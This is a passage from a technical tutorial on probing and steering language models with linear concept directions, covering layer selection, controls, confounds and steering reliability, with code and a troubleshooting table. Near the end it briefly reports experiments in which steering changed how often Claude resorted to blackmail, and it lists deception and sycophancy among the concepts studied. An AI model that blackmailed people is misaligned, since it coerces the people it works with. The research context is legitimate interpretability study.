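S is the distance between the two class averages relative to the spread within the classes. Doubling every activation leaves S the same, which helps when comparing layers, because activations differ in length between them.

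Henry warns that S is his own practical measure and doesn't always rise when the classes become easier to separate. In the earlier two-dimensional example with correlated noise, the class averages are 2 apart and each class has a total variance of 2, so S = 2/√2 = 1.41. Removing the correlation would leave S at 1.41 but lower the best linear classifier's accuracy from 99% to 84%. Adding a third coordinate with a variance of 98 and the same average in both classes would lower S to 0.2 without making classification harder. In real residual streams, a few coordinates often account for much of the variance, so S can change from one layer to the next for reasons unrelated to the concept.

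To measure how much the direction changes, Henry compares the unit-length directions u at neighbouring layers:

change at layer l = 1 − |u(l) · u(l − 1)|

The result is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. Opposite directions also give 0 because of the absolute value.

The direction can change because each layer adds to the residual stream. If d is the mean difference before a layer, and the layer adds vectors whose mean difference is e, the new mean difference is d + e. For example, if d is (1, 0) and e is (1, 2), the new difference is (2, 2), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the old one. But the class averages are now 2 apart along the old direction instead of 1. A direction from an early layer may therefore still separate the classes at a later layer, even if it no longer matches that layer's direction.

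### More than one peak

Plotting S against the layer number gives a separation curve. Henry divides the curve at the lowest point between each pair of neighbouring peaks and calls each region a concept allocation zone. Together, the zones cover every layer.

Henry found one region in 113 of the 493 combinations of concept and model, two in 225, and three or more in 155. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4b, for example, separation for the order of events in time peaks at layers 4 and 12. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, separation for credibility peaks at layers 9 and 45.

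How often a concept has several peaks depends on how large a bump must be to count as a peak. Henry counts a peak if it rises above the surrounding curve by at least 0.5% of the highest separation. He found ten regions for seven concepts in GPT-2 XL with this threshold, but seven regions when he raised it to 10%.

The directions at an early and a late peak can be quite different. In 34 combinations with more than one peak, their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Henry had predicted that early peaks would reflect individual words, so their directions would be closer to the token embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. The cosine similarity to these embeddings was about 0.02 at both peaks, as expected for random directions.

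This is weak evidence against a role for individual words, because the first layers may already have moved word information into other directions. Comparing the concept direction with the difference between two opposite words' embeddings might also have worked better, because subtracting removes whatever all embeddings share.

### How far the direction turns

For each region, Henry compared the direction at the first layer with the direction at the last. The cosine similarity averaged 0.285 over the 493 combinations of concept and model and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of them. GPT-2 small had the lowest average, at 0.103, and Qwen2.5-3B the highest, at 0.489.

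Estimation error could also make two directions differ. To measure it, Henry split each concept's pairs in half and computed a direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.970, so estimation error probably explains only a small part of the change.

The gap between 0.285 and 0.970 is still somewhat misleading. Henry measured the 0.970 at the separation peak, where the estimate is most reliable, while a region's first layer may give a noisier direction. The 0.285 also depends on how he divides the curve, because the direction can change over more layers in a wider region. If a concept has only one region, the comparison is between the model's first and last layers. The largest change in a single layer is less sensitive to region width, and it averaged 0.380, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.62 between neighbouring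 layers.

Roger also found low similarity between gender directions from different layers of GPT-J. Both results are good reasons to recompute a direction for each layer instead of reusing one from another layer.

Comparing two halves of the data also shows whether there are enough examples. Suppose the true mean difference has squared length D, and estimating it from n pairs adds noise with total variance v/n. Two independent estimates then have an expected dot product of D, and each has an expected squared length of D + v/n. Their cosine similarity is roughly

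D / (D + v/n) = 1 / (1 + c/n), where c = v/D

Henry gives a typical c of 3.3 for GPT-2 and 49 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Reaching a similarity of 0.95 takes n = 19c pairs, which is about 63 for GPT-2 and 930 for Gemma. With 250 pairs split in half, the similarity in Gemma was only 0.760.

A linear probe could still detect the concepts in Gemma about as well as in GPT-2. Removing the mean-difference direction lowered a new classifier's score on held-out examples from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2, but left it at about 0.95 in Gemma. Henry therefore treats his results on the best layer in Gemma 2 as uninformative.

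### Testing the layer after each region

Henry expected a direction to work better once it had stopped turning. So he took the direction from the last layer of each region and used it at the next layer, which he calls the handoff layer. If a region ends at the model's final layer, that layer is also the handoff layer.

He tested the directions by ablation. He removed the direction at the handoff layer of every region in one run and at every separation peak in another, then measured how much separation remained at the final layer. Less remaining separation counted as a better result. To check that the choice of direction mattered, he also removed random directions at the handoff layer. These reduced separation by an average of 0.07%, compared with 66.3% for the concept directions.

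The handoff layers did better than the peaks in 69.2% of the 493 combinations of concept and model. In the 23 models with reported effect sizes, the handoff layers removed about 8 percentage points more of the separation than the peaks on average.

But the handoff layers are also later, and later ablation has an advantage in this test because the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the difference between the classes. The last handoff layer is always the final layer, where Henry also measures separation. A fair control has to remove directions at similar depths without using the region boundaries.

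The first version of the paper reported such a control and concluded that waiting for the direction to settle improved the result by 32.5 percentage points. That control removed a direction at only one layer, while the handoff run removed directions at an average of 2.57 layers. The control layer was also earlier, at 36% of the model's depth on average, compared with 96% for the last handoff layer. The revised paper gives each handoff layer its own control layer at a similar depth.

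| Handoff layers compared with | Handoff layers did better |
|---|---|
| Separation peaks | 341 of 493 (69.2%) |
| One control layer, matched to the first handoff layer | 361 of 382 (94.5%) |
| A matched control layer for each handoff layer | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |

The last result is no better than chance (p = 0.46 in a test across models). The figure rises to 61.2% without the two Gemma 2 models and without two GPT-2 models in which ablation often increased separation. But Henry tried eight combinations of exclusions and statistical tests, and only one gave p below 0.05. He concludes that the advantage over the peaks came from depth and withdraws the claim that the boundary itself matters.

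The control is a strict test of whether the exact layer matters, but a weaker test of whether settling matters. The last region has no layers after it, so in 453 of the 493 combinations at least one control layer came from inside a region, as close as possible to the handoff layer. Directions at neighbouring layers can be quite similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 across a region boundary. The experiment therefore shows that the exact boundary is unimportant, but a settled direction could still be better than one that is turning rapidly at the same depth.

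Separation at the final layer doesn't measure a direction's effect on the model's output. In a small experiment on next-token predictions, Henry found that removing the direction at the layer where separation peaks did not reliably affect predictions more than removing it at a matched control layer.

### Layer and method compared for classification

For detection alone, the choice between a peak and a handoff layer may not matter. Henry compared the two on held-out passages for all 17 concepts in six models, using AUROC, the detection measure from the AxBench experiments. With the mean difference, the average scores at the two layers differed by 0.0055, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. With the first principal component of the differences within pairs, the average scores were practically identical.

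Changing the estimator at a fixed layer made a larger difference:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.998 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.997 |
| Mean difference | 0.965 |

The mean difference scored at least 0.99 in more than half of the 102 combinations, and logistic regression improved on it by only 0.002 in those cases. In the 22 combinations where the mean difference scored below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119 on average. Most of these hard cases involved deception, threat severity, causation or authorisation (whether someone has permission to act).

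Fitting logistic regression to saved activations takes little compute, so it is worth trying before searching for a special layer. These figures apply to classification, though. In the experiments on truth and pleasantness, the direction that classified better was often worse for steering. The same language models also generated both the training and test passages, so accuracy on ordinary text may be lower.

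### Middle layers, the last layer and harder concepts

Henry's ablation test favours late layers, but he didn't compare his chosen layers with the final layer alone. Across 28 models, he found that separation declined modestly after its last peak, to an average of about 85% of the peak value at the final layer.

In other studies, the best layers were more often in the middle of the model. Lee and colleagues describe work on political perspective in which probing and steering both worked best in the middle layers of three 7-billion-parameter models. In a study of six properties, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, the best layer was the 15th of 28. But for the locations of places and the release dates of books, probe performance levelled off about halfway through the model instead of declining.

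*Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) explains the general advantage of intermediate layers through information theory, geometry and the stability of the vectors. Most of the non-linear arrangements in Lee and colleagues' survey come from the last layer, which is another reason not to choose that layer by default.

The definition of the concept can matter as much as the layer. One study in the survey used a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes scored only 62% to 75% at reading whether a square held a black or a white piece. Probes that instead read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A search over layers using only the black-or-white definition would have missed how well the model represented the board.

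More complex concepts tend to appear later, as Jin and colleagues also report in *Exploring Concept Depth*. In Henry's data, the average depth at which separation peaked ranged from 21% of the way through the model for specificity (how detailed a text is) to 81% for unauthorised data transfer. However, the order of the concepts varied between models. For the 17 concepts, the median rank correlation between a model's order and the overall order was 0.40, where 1 means identical orders.

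Even this moderate agreement depends on how one defines a concept's depth. For seven concepts, Henry found a median correlation of 0.43 when he defined depth by the tallest peak, but only 0.05 when he used the region that scored highest on a combination of height, width and how concentrated the activations were along one direction. A concept's complexity can therefore suggest where to start looking, but it can't replace measuring the model's layers.

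### Choosing a layer without the test data

The following procedure uses separate data for choosing the layer and for the final test.

1. Divide the labelled pairs into a training set, a selection set and a test set. Keep both members of a pair in the same set, because they often share most of their wording. If the direction has to work on new topics, keep each topic in one set as well.
2. Compute a direction at every layer, and at the token embedding, using only the training set. Check how well directions from two halves of this set agree. If agreement is poor, collect more pairs before comparing layers.
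3. Score each direction on the selection set in the way you plan to use it. For detection, measure classification. For steering, generate text and judge the output.
4. Choose the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of the best. Small differences are often noise, and an earlier layer takes less computation.
5. Score the chosen layer once on the test set, along with the embedding as a baseline.

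The code below runs steps 2 to 4 for detection. `P` and `N` hold the training activations from the earlier `collect` function, with the two members of each pair in the same position. `P_sel` and `N_sel` hold the selection activations.

```python
def unit(P, N):
    d = P.mean(0) - N.mean(0)
    return d / d.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)

order = torch.randperm(len(P))
a, b = order[::2], order[1::2]
agreement = (unit(P[a], N[a]) * unit(P[b], N[b])).sum(-1)

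correct = ((P_sel - N_sel) * unit(P, N)).sum(-1) > 0
accuracy = correct.float().mean(0)
best = accuracy.max()
error = (best * (1 - best) / len(P_sel)).sqrt()
row = (accuracy >= best - error).nonzero()[0].item()
```

`agreement` contains one cosine similarity for the embedding and one for each layer. `accuracy` is the share of selection pairs in which the positive text has the higher projection. With 100 selection pairs and a best accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the code picks the earliest row with at least 87%. Row 0 is the embedding, and the code picks it if no layer is clearly more accurate. If several rows reach 100%, the selection pairs are too easy to show which of those rows is best, and harder pairs would be more informative.

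The chosen layer may change with the selection set, but this needn't matter much. In eight models, Henry chose handoff layers using one half of the pairs and tested them on the other half. The two halves led to the same layer only 55% of the time. Yet the handoff layer beat the peak in 83.6% of cases when he chose and tested it on different halves, compared with 84.3% when he used the same half for both.

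## Why a learned direction can give an unclear result

Choosing the layer on separate data avoids one mistake, but the learned direction can still give an unclear result. It may classify every training text correctly but perform no better than chance on new ones, or it may steer well on average but move a third of the inputs the wrong way. A few causes account for most of these results, and a control can reveal each one.

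### Perfect training scores from too few examples

A linear classifier on GPT-2 small's residual stream has 769 adjustable numbers: 768 weights and a constant. Take 769 activations, give them any labels at all, and write each label y as +1 or −1. The classifier fits every label if

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i from 1 to 769

Fitting a 768-dimensional direction and a bias to the labels of 769 activations gives 769 linear equations in 769 unknowns. These equations have exactly one solution if the activations are in general position, meaning that no 769 of them lie on one flat 767-dimensional surface. A perfect score on 769 or fewer training activations is therefore no evidence that the labels mean anything. Even with 1,538 activations in general position, a flat boundary can separate half of all possible labellings.

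The mean difference also separates its own training data better than new data. Suppose 24 positive and 24 negative activations, as many as in the earlier code example, are pure noise with variance 1 in each of 768 dimensions. The class averages are then about √(768 × 2/24) = 8 apart, while each class has a standard deviation of only about 1 along the line between them. The classes hardly overlap along that line, although the direction would be useless on new noise. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect is smaller, but the training score is still unreliable.

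A small training set can also make a probe miss information that the activations contain. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes probes on a 5,376-dimensional activation space. On one sensitivity control, the probe's score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. A failure with 218 examples would have been weak evidence that the model lacked the information.

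### Shuffled labels and random directions

To find out what score chance produces, you can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows why the choice of layer matters. Its probes detect correctness in medical question answering. With shuffled training labels, their AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but at the best layer it averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.622 in one of 16 combinations of model and writing style. The probes with real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77, higher than any of the shuffled-label scores, but a best-layer score of 0.6 would have been weak evidence that a probe had learned to detect correctness.

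The code below runs this test on the activations from the layer search, using the `unit` function defined earlier. Swapping the two members of a pair reverses its label.

```python
def shuffled(P, N):
    swap = (torch.rand(len(P)) < 0.5)[:, None, None]
    return torch.where(swap, N, P), torch.where(swap, P, N)

def best_accuracy(P, N, P_sel, N_sel):
    right = ((P_sel - N_sel) * unit(P, N)).sum(-1) > 0
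    return right.float().mean(0).max()

real = best_accuracy(P, N, P_sel, N_sel)
null = torch.stack([
    best_accuracy(*shuffled(P, N), *shuffled(P_sel, N_sel))
    for _ in range(1000)])
p = (1 + (null >= real).sum()) / 1001
```

`p` estimates how often shuffled labels would do at least as well as the real ones at their best layer. You can compute it without running the model again.

The code shuffles the selection pairs as well as the training pairs. If you shuffle only the training labels, the direction is still a random mixture of real differences between positive and negative texts. A strong concept can dominate that mixture with either sign, so one run may score near 100% and the next near 0%. The average over many runs is about 50%, but a single run can be misleading.

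Testing random directions measures how well an arbitrary direction separates the classes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that random vectors stayed near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer of six models. The average has to be near 0.5, because a vector and its negative are equally likely and their scores add up to 1. The spread is more informative, and here it was narrow. In the pleasantness experiment on Llama 2, by contrast, random directions reached about 60% after the researchers flipped those that scored below 50%.

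### Control tasks for memorised words

If the same words occur in the training and test texts, a probe can score well by learning a separate label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily probes do this. They trained probes on word vectors from ELMo, an early model whose vectors depend on context, to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in about 40,000 sentences.

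The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
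| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network scored 0.1 points higher on the real task but was also far better at memorising. Limiting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also helped, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

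The control also affects comparisons between layers. A probe on ELMo's first layer was more accurate on the real task than one on its second layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second-layer probe was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Part of the first layer's lead may therefore come from easier access to word identity. The same concern applies to a transformer's token embeddings, where word identity is easiest to read.

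For the earlier sentences about films and meals, a control task would give each adjective a random label and test the direction on new sentences with the same adjectives. The code instead tests the real labels on new adjectives, which is simpler and removes the shortcut.

Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure for control tasks assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, but that success also depends on how clearly the vectors identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested otherwise.

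The same design works for shortcuts other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5.

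### Directions that change from sample to sample

A classifier can work on new texts even when the direction itself is poorly estimated. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, using 100 pairs of messages in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba. One message in each pair sounded pleased and the other annoyed, and the pairs covered 25 topics. The researchers ran the messages through three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama, a model for African languages.

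The researchers chose a layer using ten topics. They then repeatedly split the other 15 topics into two groups, computed a mean-difference direction from each group, and measured the cosine similarity of the two directions. No topic appeared in both groups, so shared subject matter could not make the directions look alike. With last-token activations, the average similarity was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

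The smallest Gemma model had a similarity of only 0.101 on Yoruba, but a logistic regression probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of messages on new topics correctly. Different samples can produce different directions that each contain some of the sentiment information.

The earlier formula for split-half agreement, 1/(1 + c/n), gives a rough estimate of how much data is needed. With about 30 pairs in each group, the Yoruba similarity of 0.101 implies that c is about 270, so reaching 0.95 would take around 5,000 pairs per group. The best English result would need only about 85. These estimates are loose because pairs on the same topic aren't independent and because the Yoruba similarity ranged from −0.117 to 0.275 when the researchers divided the topics differently.

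It is unclear why Yoruba did worst. The models' tokenizers split each Yoruba word into 2.6 to 3.0 tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for English, but the models may also have seen much less Yoruba in training. Said and colleagues don't claim that tokenization is the cause.

The choice of estimator also mattered. Mean-difference directions agreed better between samples than logistic regression weights did in all 23 usable comparisons.

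A direction can also become outdated when the model changes. Nabi compared the directions for reasoning and factual recall in Qwen3-0.6B with those in a version trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Newly trained probes still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, but the old and new mean-difference directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.453 across layers. Sampling error may explain part of the difference, but the activations for identical prompts had also changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.489 at the final layer. Recomputing a direction after every model update is therefore safer.

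### Length and other confounds

A confound is a property other than the concept that also differs between the classes. A probe trained on shuffled labels can't reveal a confound, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both the concept and the confound. Nabi's random-label probe scored 48.75%, near chance, on the reasoning and recall prompts, even though word frequencies alone separated the same prompts with 96% accuracy.

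Nabi's first dataset had a worse confound. It compared competition maths problems with short factual questions, and 96.5% of the prompts could be classified correctly from length alone. Pairing prompts of nearly equal length left only 20 examples, too few to test a 1,024-dimensional probe. Nabi then added two more datasets and matched the number of prompts from each class within each ten-token band of prompt length. This left 400 examples and reduced the accuracy of classifying by length alone to 64.75%, which is still above chance.

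Matching examples on one property doesn't remove their differences in others, as the word-frequency result shows. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore requires two controls, one with random labels and one with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. A direction is interesting to the extent that it outperforms that classifier.

Said and colleagues checked for length differently. They averaged the two activations in each pair, then took the mean difference between long and short pairs as the length direction. They rejected any layer where the absolute cosine similarity between this direction and the sentiment direction was above 0.15.

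Without a check against the length direction, a search for the most consistent sentiment direction would have chosen layer 2 of AfroLlama for Yoruba when activations were averaged over all tokens. The sentiment directions from different topics agreed closely there, with a similarity of 0.943. But the sentiment direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the length direction, so it was almost exactly a direction for length.

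The averaging itself may be responsible. Many transformers give the first token an activation far longer than any other. If b is that activation and r is the average of the rest, the average over T tokens is

r + (b − r)/T

Changing T alone then moves the average along b − r. If annoyed messages are slightly longer than pleased ones, the difference between their means includes this shift. Said and colleagues included the special start token in their averages, so one could test this explanation by recomputing the averages without that token.

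The cut-off of 0.15 is somewhat arbitrary. No layer passed it in this case, but one would have passed at 0.20. Varying the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any layer passed, in 8 of 24 combinations of model, language and averaging method.

If two properties always agree in the training data, you can't use that data to determine which one a learned direction tracks. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth direction fitted only on episodes with an "ally" failed completely at one layer in episodes with a "rival", while a direction fitted on both kinds of episode recovered the truth perfectly. Resolving this kind of confound requires examples in which the properties disagree, rather than more examples of the same kind.

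Testing on held-out topics can expose this problem if they differ enough from the training topics. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes leaving entire types of scenario out of training, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising a familiar kind of event. Holding out random sentences from the same scenarios would be a much easier test.

### Training pairs that disagree

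Even with clean, balanced data, a behaviour can lack a single direction that works for every input. Braun studied this with his 36 sets of questions for the Llama 2 chat model. One set measures a preference for immediate rewards by asking, for example, whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

For each behaviour, Braun computed the mean difference from 250 pairs at layer 13 and added it while the model answered 500 new questions. The effect on a question is the change in

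score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

On average, steering moved answers towards the target behaviour, but about a third of answers moved away from it. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

You would expect a vector with no consistent effect to go the wrong way on about 50% of questions, so that share doesn't mean the vector is backwards. A vector can also be unreliable when its average effect is positive. If the effects on individual questions follow a normal distribution, a third go the wrong way when the average effect is 0.43 standard deviations, and 3% do when it is about 1.9.

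Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well. The first was the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean difference. If all the differences have the same length, this average equals the length of the mean difference divided by that common length. The lengths given earlier for Braun's pairs therefore give average similarities of roughly 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and under 0.25 for the hardest. The average would be 0.06 for 250 unrelated differences at right angles to one another.

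The second was how far apart the two classes lie along the direction:

d′ = distance between the class averages / standard deviation within the classes

Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. Braun computed d′ on the same activations used to learn the direction, which inflates it, although this matters less when ranking behaviours with equal amounts of data. The two predictors also correlate with each other, so their evidence partly overlaps.

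The first measurement takes two lines of code:

```python
diff = P - N
cosine = (diff * unit(P, N)).sum(-1) / diff.norm(dim=-1)
```

`cosine.mean(0)` gives the average at each depth, but pairs with a negative value are also worth checking. Suppose three quarters of the pairs differ by (2, 0) and the rest by (−2, 1). The mean difference is (1, 0.25), which has a cosine similarity of −0.76 with the second group's differences. Steering along it would probably push inputs like those in the second group the wrong way. Reading a few of the pairs with negative values may show that the label covers two different behaviours.

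Agreement among the pairs is less useful for comparing prompt designs. In Braun's comparison of seven designs, an instruction made the pairs agree without making the direction steer better. With every design, between 29% and 43% of the answers moved the wrong way. The directions differed, but for many pairs of designs the effects on the 36 behaviours had a correlation above 0.8, so a behaviour that was hard to steer with one design was usually hard to steer with the others. The effects on individual questions were much less alike, and for some designs they were negatively correlated.

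Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found the same unreliability in 40 datasets. They steered the Llama 2 chat model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to each input's answer scores. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes.

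Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which answer was "A" and which was "B", so the letter could not affect the direction much. Even so, some behaviours were easier to steer when the matching answer was "A", and others when it was "B". For yes-or-no questions, steering generally worked better towards "Yes". Balanced training data can't fix this bias, because it lies in how strongly the model responds to the vector on a given input. Reporting the effect separately for each answer format at least makes the bias visible.

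They also changed the prompts, for example by adding an instruction to show or suppress the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to keep working, but the average effect was smaller, especially in Qwen. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a limitation, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

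Both models tended to be hard to steer on the same datasets, which suggests the cause is the data or the behaviour rather than one model. Tan and colleagues suggest that these datasets may be too small or poorly made, that the models may treat each behaviour as several different ones, or that no single direction represents it.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts don't fit on a line, and the days of the week are a well-known example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent them in order around a circle.

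Representing a circle takes two coordinates, as does representing any pair of unrelated features, such as latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues therefore call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. On a circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, so the coordinates aren't independent under any rotation.

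To see what a single direction does to such a concept, number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The mean difference between Monday and the other days points along the first coordinate. Monday scores 1 on it, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. The direction separates Monday from the other days but can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday.

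Steering fails in a more confusing way. Moving from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78), but adding the same vector to Thursday gives a point between Wednesday and Thursday instead of Friday. Averaging the "one day later" differences over all seven days gives exactly zero, because each day is added once and subtracted once. More data would only bring the estimate closer to zero.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

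However, the weekday circle seems to consist of seven separate states rather than a continuous scale. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used TransformerLens to move activations around the circle in small steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, though part of this pattern came from the scores of the weekday names themselves.

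Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues also found these shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Adding a vector of the same length that lay outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

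For prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the circle's centre along the line for one of the days, rather than into the gap between them. A point interpolated halfway between Monday and Tuesday therefore has no obvious meaning, even though it lies on a smooth curve through real activations.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, describe a concept as a distribution of directions instead of a single one. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions for each concept. They trained 1,000 logistic regression probes, each on a random sample of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative descriptions. They calculated the mean and variance of the probe weights in each dimension and sampled new directions from the corresponding normal distribution. They report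 that the sampled directions steered models towards more joyful film reviews while keeping the text fluent.

Probes trained on different samples would differ even if the concept had only one true direction. Their spread therefore shows how far to trust any single estimate, but it isn't evidence that the concept occupies many directions. You can distinguish sampling error from a concept that needs several dimensions by increasing the sample size. Spread caused by sampling shrinks, while the seven weekdays still need two dimensions.

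Another test is to compare a linear probe with a small neural network on held-out examples. If the network scores much higher, that suggests one direction can't capture the concept. For one transformer in *Refit the Probe* (2026), the network scored 0.969 and the linear probe 0.961, so the linear probe missed very little. The test examples need words that weren't in the training examples, because neural networks memorise words more easily than linear probes do.

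### Information the model may not use

GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, when random guessing would get about 7. The information is readable, but GPT-2 can't use it for this task. Even good performance doesn't show that a model uses the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and others, which concludes that Llama represents cyclic concepts in a circle but reasons about them with ordinary base-10 addition.

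A simple first check is to compare a probe's prediction with the model's answer in the same run, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) does for questions about which of two events causes the other. If the probe is right and the answer is wrong, the information was available but didn't determine the output.

Testing more directly whether a model uses a direction requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues removed the direction a probe had found and measured the change in the model's performance. But the probe's direction may include much that the model ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a true-or-false probe for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into sparse autoencoder features. It ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly the model's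 answer responds to them, and the two rankings overlap by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the direction that recovered the truth perfectly had no effect when the researchers added it to one model at four strengths. At each strength, the model answered truthfully in none of 1,000 rival episodes, so the true rate is at most about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the largest vector was 8.6% as long as a typical activation. In the experiments on Claude, emotion vectors at 5% changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, while the shifts in its preferences came from vectors at 50%. A null result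 at small strengths therefore doesn't rule out an effect at larger ones.

Removing a direction can also leave the output unchanged because other directions carry the same information. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the concept. If a new probe can still detect the concept after the removal, the model may still be able to use it, so an unchanged output is not evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

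### From symptom to next test

The same symptom can have several causes, so the table lists the most likely cause for each, and a test that would help confirm it or rule it out.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy is near 100% but held-out accuracy is near 50% | Too few examples for the number of dimensions | Add examples and see whether held-out accuracy rises |
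| Only the best layer is slightly above chance | Picking the highest of many noisy scores | Compare with the best layer under shuffled labels |
| Random directions score well above 50% | The classes differ along directions in which activations vary strongly, or flipped signs inflate the score | Look at the spread of many random directions without flipping any |
| Accuracy is high on familiar words but not on new ones | The probe has memorised words | Run a control task, then hold out words |
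| Two halves of the data give different directions | Sampling error | Resample the estimate with more pairs and check whether agreement rises |
| Accuracy drops on new topics or contexts | A confound in the training data | Hold out whole topics and add examples in which the two properties disagree |
| Length or word counts classify almost as well as the direction | A surface confound | Match the classes on that property and recompute the direction |
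| Steering works on average but often goes the wrong way | The training pairs disagree, or the answer format matters | Check each pair's cosine similarity with the direction and split the results by answer format |
| The mean difference stays close to zero as data grows | The differences cancel, as they do on a circle | Plot the leading principal components and fit a two-dimensional probe |
| A probe reads the concept but steering does nothing | The model doesn't use the direction, or the vector is too small | Increase the strength and compare with random vectors of the same length |
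| Removing the direction leaves the output unchanged | Other directions carry the concept, or the model doesn't use it | Train a new probe after the removal |
| A direction stops working after a model update | The model now represents the concept along another direction | Recompute the direction and compare it with the old one |
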